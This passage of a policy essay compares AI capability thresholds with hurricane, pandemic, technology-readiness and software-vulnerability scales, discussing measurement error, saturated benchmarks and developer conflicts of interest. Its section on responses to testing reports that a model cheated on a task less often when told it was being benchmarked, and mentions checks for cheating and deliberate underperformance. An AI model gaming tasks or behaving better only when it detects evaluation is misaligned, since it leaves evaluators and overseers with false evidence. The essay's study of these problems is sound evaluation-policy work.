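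Developers could use such incidents to calibrate the mild end of a scale, but extending it to disasters would require a large extrapolation. Real records can also mislead people. Pandemic planners who had H5N1 in mind prepared for a much deadlier virus than the one that came. The lack of records is a smaller problem for some kinds of misuse. If criminals use AI to attack software, the attacks may show up on the same sensors that EPSS relies on, although they may not reveal that AI was involved.

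### Known quantities and inferred abilities

A hurricane's wind speed is a physical quantity, and two good instruments in the same place should agree on it. Researchers have to infer an AI system's ability from how it does on a set of tasks, and a different set can give a different result. Lee reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that the central estimate was about 14.5 hours, but adding or removing a single task might have changed it to 8 or 20.

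AI time horizons also depend on how task length is defined. METR bases its task lengths mostly on the times of people who succeed. ErnestScribbler finds that taking failed human attempts into account raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, with no change in what any AI system can do. METR's method may also partly explain the trend. *How to game the METR plot* argues that METR's choice of curve, its focus on models likely to set a record, and its use of the kinds of task that developers are trying to improve on almost automatically produce a straight line on the chart.

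Physical scales also depend on inference. Analysts lowered their estimate of Katrina's wind by ten knots after the storm. Thermometers containing different liquids gave conflicting readings for more than a century before physicists defined temperature in a way that didn't depend on the liquid. People found thermometers useful throughout that time, so an AI measure could also be useful before anyone has a good theory of what it measures.

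But the size of the error matters for a trigger. An error of ten knots was less than a tenth of Katrina's wind speed, while the top of the range for Opus 4.6 was 13 times the bottom. A town could allow for an error like Katrina's by acting one category early. A rule that took effect at 12 hours would have given a developer almost no guidance on what to do with Opus 4.6. This difference weakens the comparison with hurricanes more than the comparison with readiness levels or the Human Development Index, which don't measure physical quantities either.

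### Tests that wear out

The wind ranges of the Saffir-Simpson scale have barely changed since 1975. AI tests stay useful for much less time. Sarma and colleagues report that scores on leading tests often reach their ceiling within two years of the test's release. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath, 99.9 percent on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 and 100 percent on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench. These scores leave little or no room on any of the three tests to show that a later model is better.

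AI models quickly reached the 16-hour limit of METR's tasks too. In January 2026, the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* gave the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 as 4 hours and 50 minutes, and METR added its warning about the limit in May. Even after METR brought in longer tasks, the title of Kinniment and colleagues' November update described AI abilities as "getting harder to measure".

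Testers also have little time with each model. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, delivered preliminary findings on October 30 and sent its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model four days later. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, and its 2026 list of recent models it had not measured included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Sarma and colleagues conclude that annual assessments would be too slow if AI became transformative in the late 2020s. They recommend tracking several indicators continuously, using private test questions and benchmarks that get new questions every month.

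A test can still work as a trigger after the best models all get perfect scores on it. It can no longer rank those models, but a trigger only needs to show whether a model has reached a certain level. If the test is as hard as the dangerous task, a perfect score means that the safeguards should be in place. If the test is easier than the task, every new model meets the trigger, and the developer has to judge which ones are dangerous.

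EPSS, which scores software vulnerabilities, is on its fifth version, and its scores still mean the same thing. AI evaluators could also replace their tests without changing what a threshold means. But EPSS's designers can compare each version's scores with later attacks, while AI evaluators have no such outcome against which to check a loss-of-control threshold.

### When developers and models respond to the test

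Measuring a hurricane's wind doesn't weaken the storm, but an AI developer knows in advance which test results would require stronger safeguards. The 166 experts surveyed in 2024 for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) generally agreed that conflicts of interest can influence how people set and evaluate thresholds, and that companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below them.

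AI companies sometimes have a reason to want a high score. OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra's 100 percent on ExploitBench as an achievement. A company may want a high hacking score when it is selling a model to security teams and a low one when a high score would delay a release. If the same public test were used for both sales and release decisions, the company would lose sales by hiding the ability.

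With AI, the system being measured may respond to the measurement, and so may its developer. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment that tempted models to cheat on a task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it. These results are tentative, since they come from a couple of days' work with one added line in one setting, and peralice chose the line because it had seemed the most revealing in earlier tests. They also concern honesty rather than ability. But a developer who tested Fable 5.2 only with the added line would have thought it much more honest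 than it was without the line.

The experiment fits the report by Bengio and colleagues that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Evaluators can look for this. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review the reasoning that GPT-5 wrote while working. The review caught many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's answers to a checklist gave METR more confidence that the results weren't misleading. These checks work only if the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing and the company answers accurately. METR expected extending them to more capable models to take considerable work.

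Most of the other fields have a weaker version of this problem. Contractors want high readiness levels, countries have reasons to hide outbreaks, and attackers switch to flaws that defenders have left unfixed. Hurricanes are the exception, so the hurricane scale is a poor guide to how people will behave once a score has bad consequences for them.

### Who needs a simple number

A coastal family may have a day to decide whether to leave, so it needs a warning it can understand in minutes. An AI company's safety team can spend weeks on a full profile of a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) assesses biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement separately, each with its own tests. Combining the results into one number would save such a team very little effort.

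The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed don't seem to have prioritized simplicity either. They generally agreed that thresholds should be verifiable by outsiders, enforceable, justified and future-proof, and should account for uncertainty. The survey also asked whether thresholds should be easy to communicate and quantitative, but the summary of what participants agreed on includes neither quality. Specialists may undervalue simplicity because they need it least.

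Some audiences need simple triggers. A company's board may have an hour to discuss a release, legislators have to write a rule that a court can apply, and the public has to judge whether the company kept its promise. The triggers that Sarma and colleagues suggest for rethinking government plans are simple enough for all three groups. They include AI completing several-week software projects by itself and AI automating more than half of AI research.

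Outsiders often can't read the full profile anyway. Anthropic said it redacted METR's October assessment to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose whether anything was redacted and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore at least know what kind of evidence is missing, but they have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

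A profile also leaves more room for discretion. A team under pressure to release a model can usually find a few scores out of ten that support doing so. The people best able to read an AI profile often work for the company that would lose money from a delay, whereas a hurricane forecaster gains nothing when a town doesn't evacuate. Safety teams' ability to handle detail is a good reason to give them a profile, but not to let them decide what it requires after seeing the scores.

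### Which case is the closest match

| Case | Who measures | What can respond to the measurement | Records to check it against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane categories | Public forecasters | Nothing in the storm | More than a century of storms |
| Pandemic scales | Health agencies | Countries can hide outbreaks | A few pandemics and yearly influenza |
| Readiness levels | Often the team building the technology | The team can argue for a higher level | Costs and delays of past programs |
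| Human Development Index | A UN agency | Governments can work on their rank | Decades of national statistics |
| Vulnerability scores | Software makers and outside organizations | Attackers can switch targets | Millions of attempted attacks |
| AI capability thresholds | Mostly the developer | Developers can train toward a test, and models may recognize it | Smaller incidents, but no loss-of-control disaster |

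Software vulnerability scores are arguably the closest match, though this depends on which features matter most. Attackers adapt to defenses, the harm depends on where the software runs, and defenders may have only days to act. CISA's table of deadlines already accounts for some of this by including whether a system is open to the internet and whether attackers can automate the attack. A similar table for AI could include what tools a model has and who can use it. The two problems overlap for cyberattacks, because an AI system that is good at hacking does its damage through the same software flaws.

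The comparison with AI is weakest where vulnerability scoring has worked best. EPSS lets defenders skip so many repairs because its designers could learn from millions of attempted attacks. A software flaw also behaves the same whether or not it is being scored, which may not be true of an AI model. Defenders can usually remove a flaw with an update, but retraining a model to remove a dangerous ability may also remove a useful one, and it is harder to confirm that the dangerous ability is gone.

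Readiness levels are a better comparison for self-grading. Their definitions are in words that people interpret differently, their assessors may work for the organization that benefits, and awkward results can be waived. Assessing readiness also involves asking whether parts that work separately will work together, which is the question that matters most for loss of control. Readiness levels are therefore probably a better guide to that danger than vulnerability scores. But engineers pursue a higher readiness level on purpose and have good reason to demonstrate it, whereas a dangerous AI ability can be a by-product of training for something else, so the developer has to look for it.
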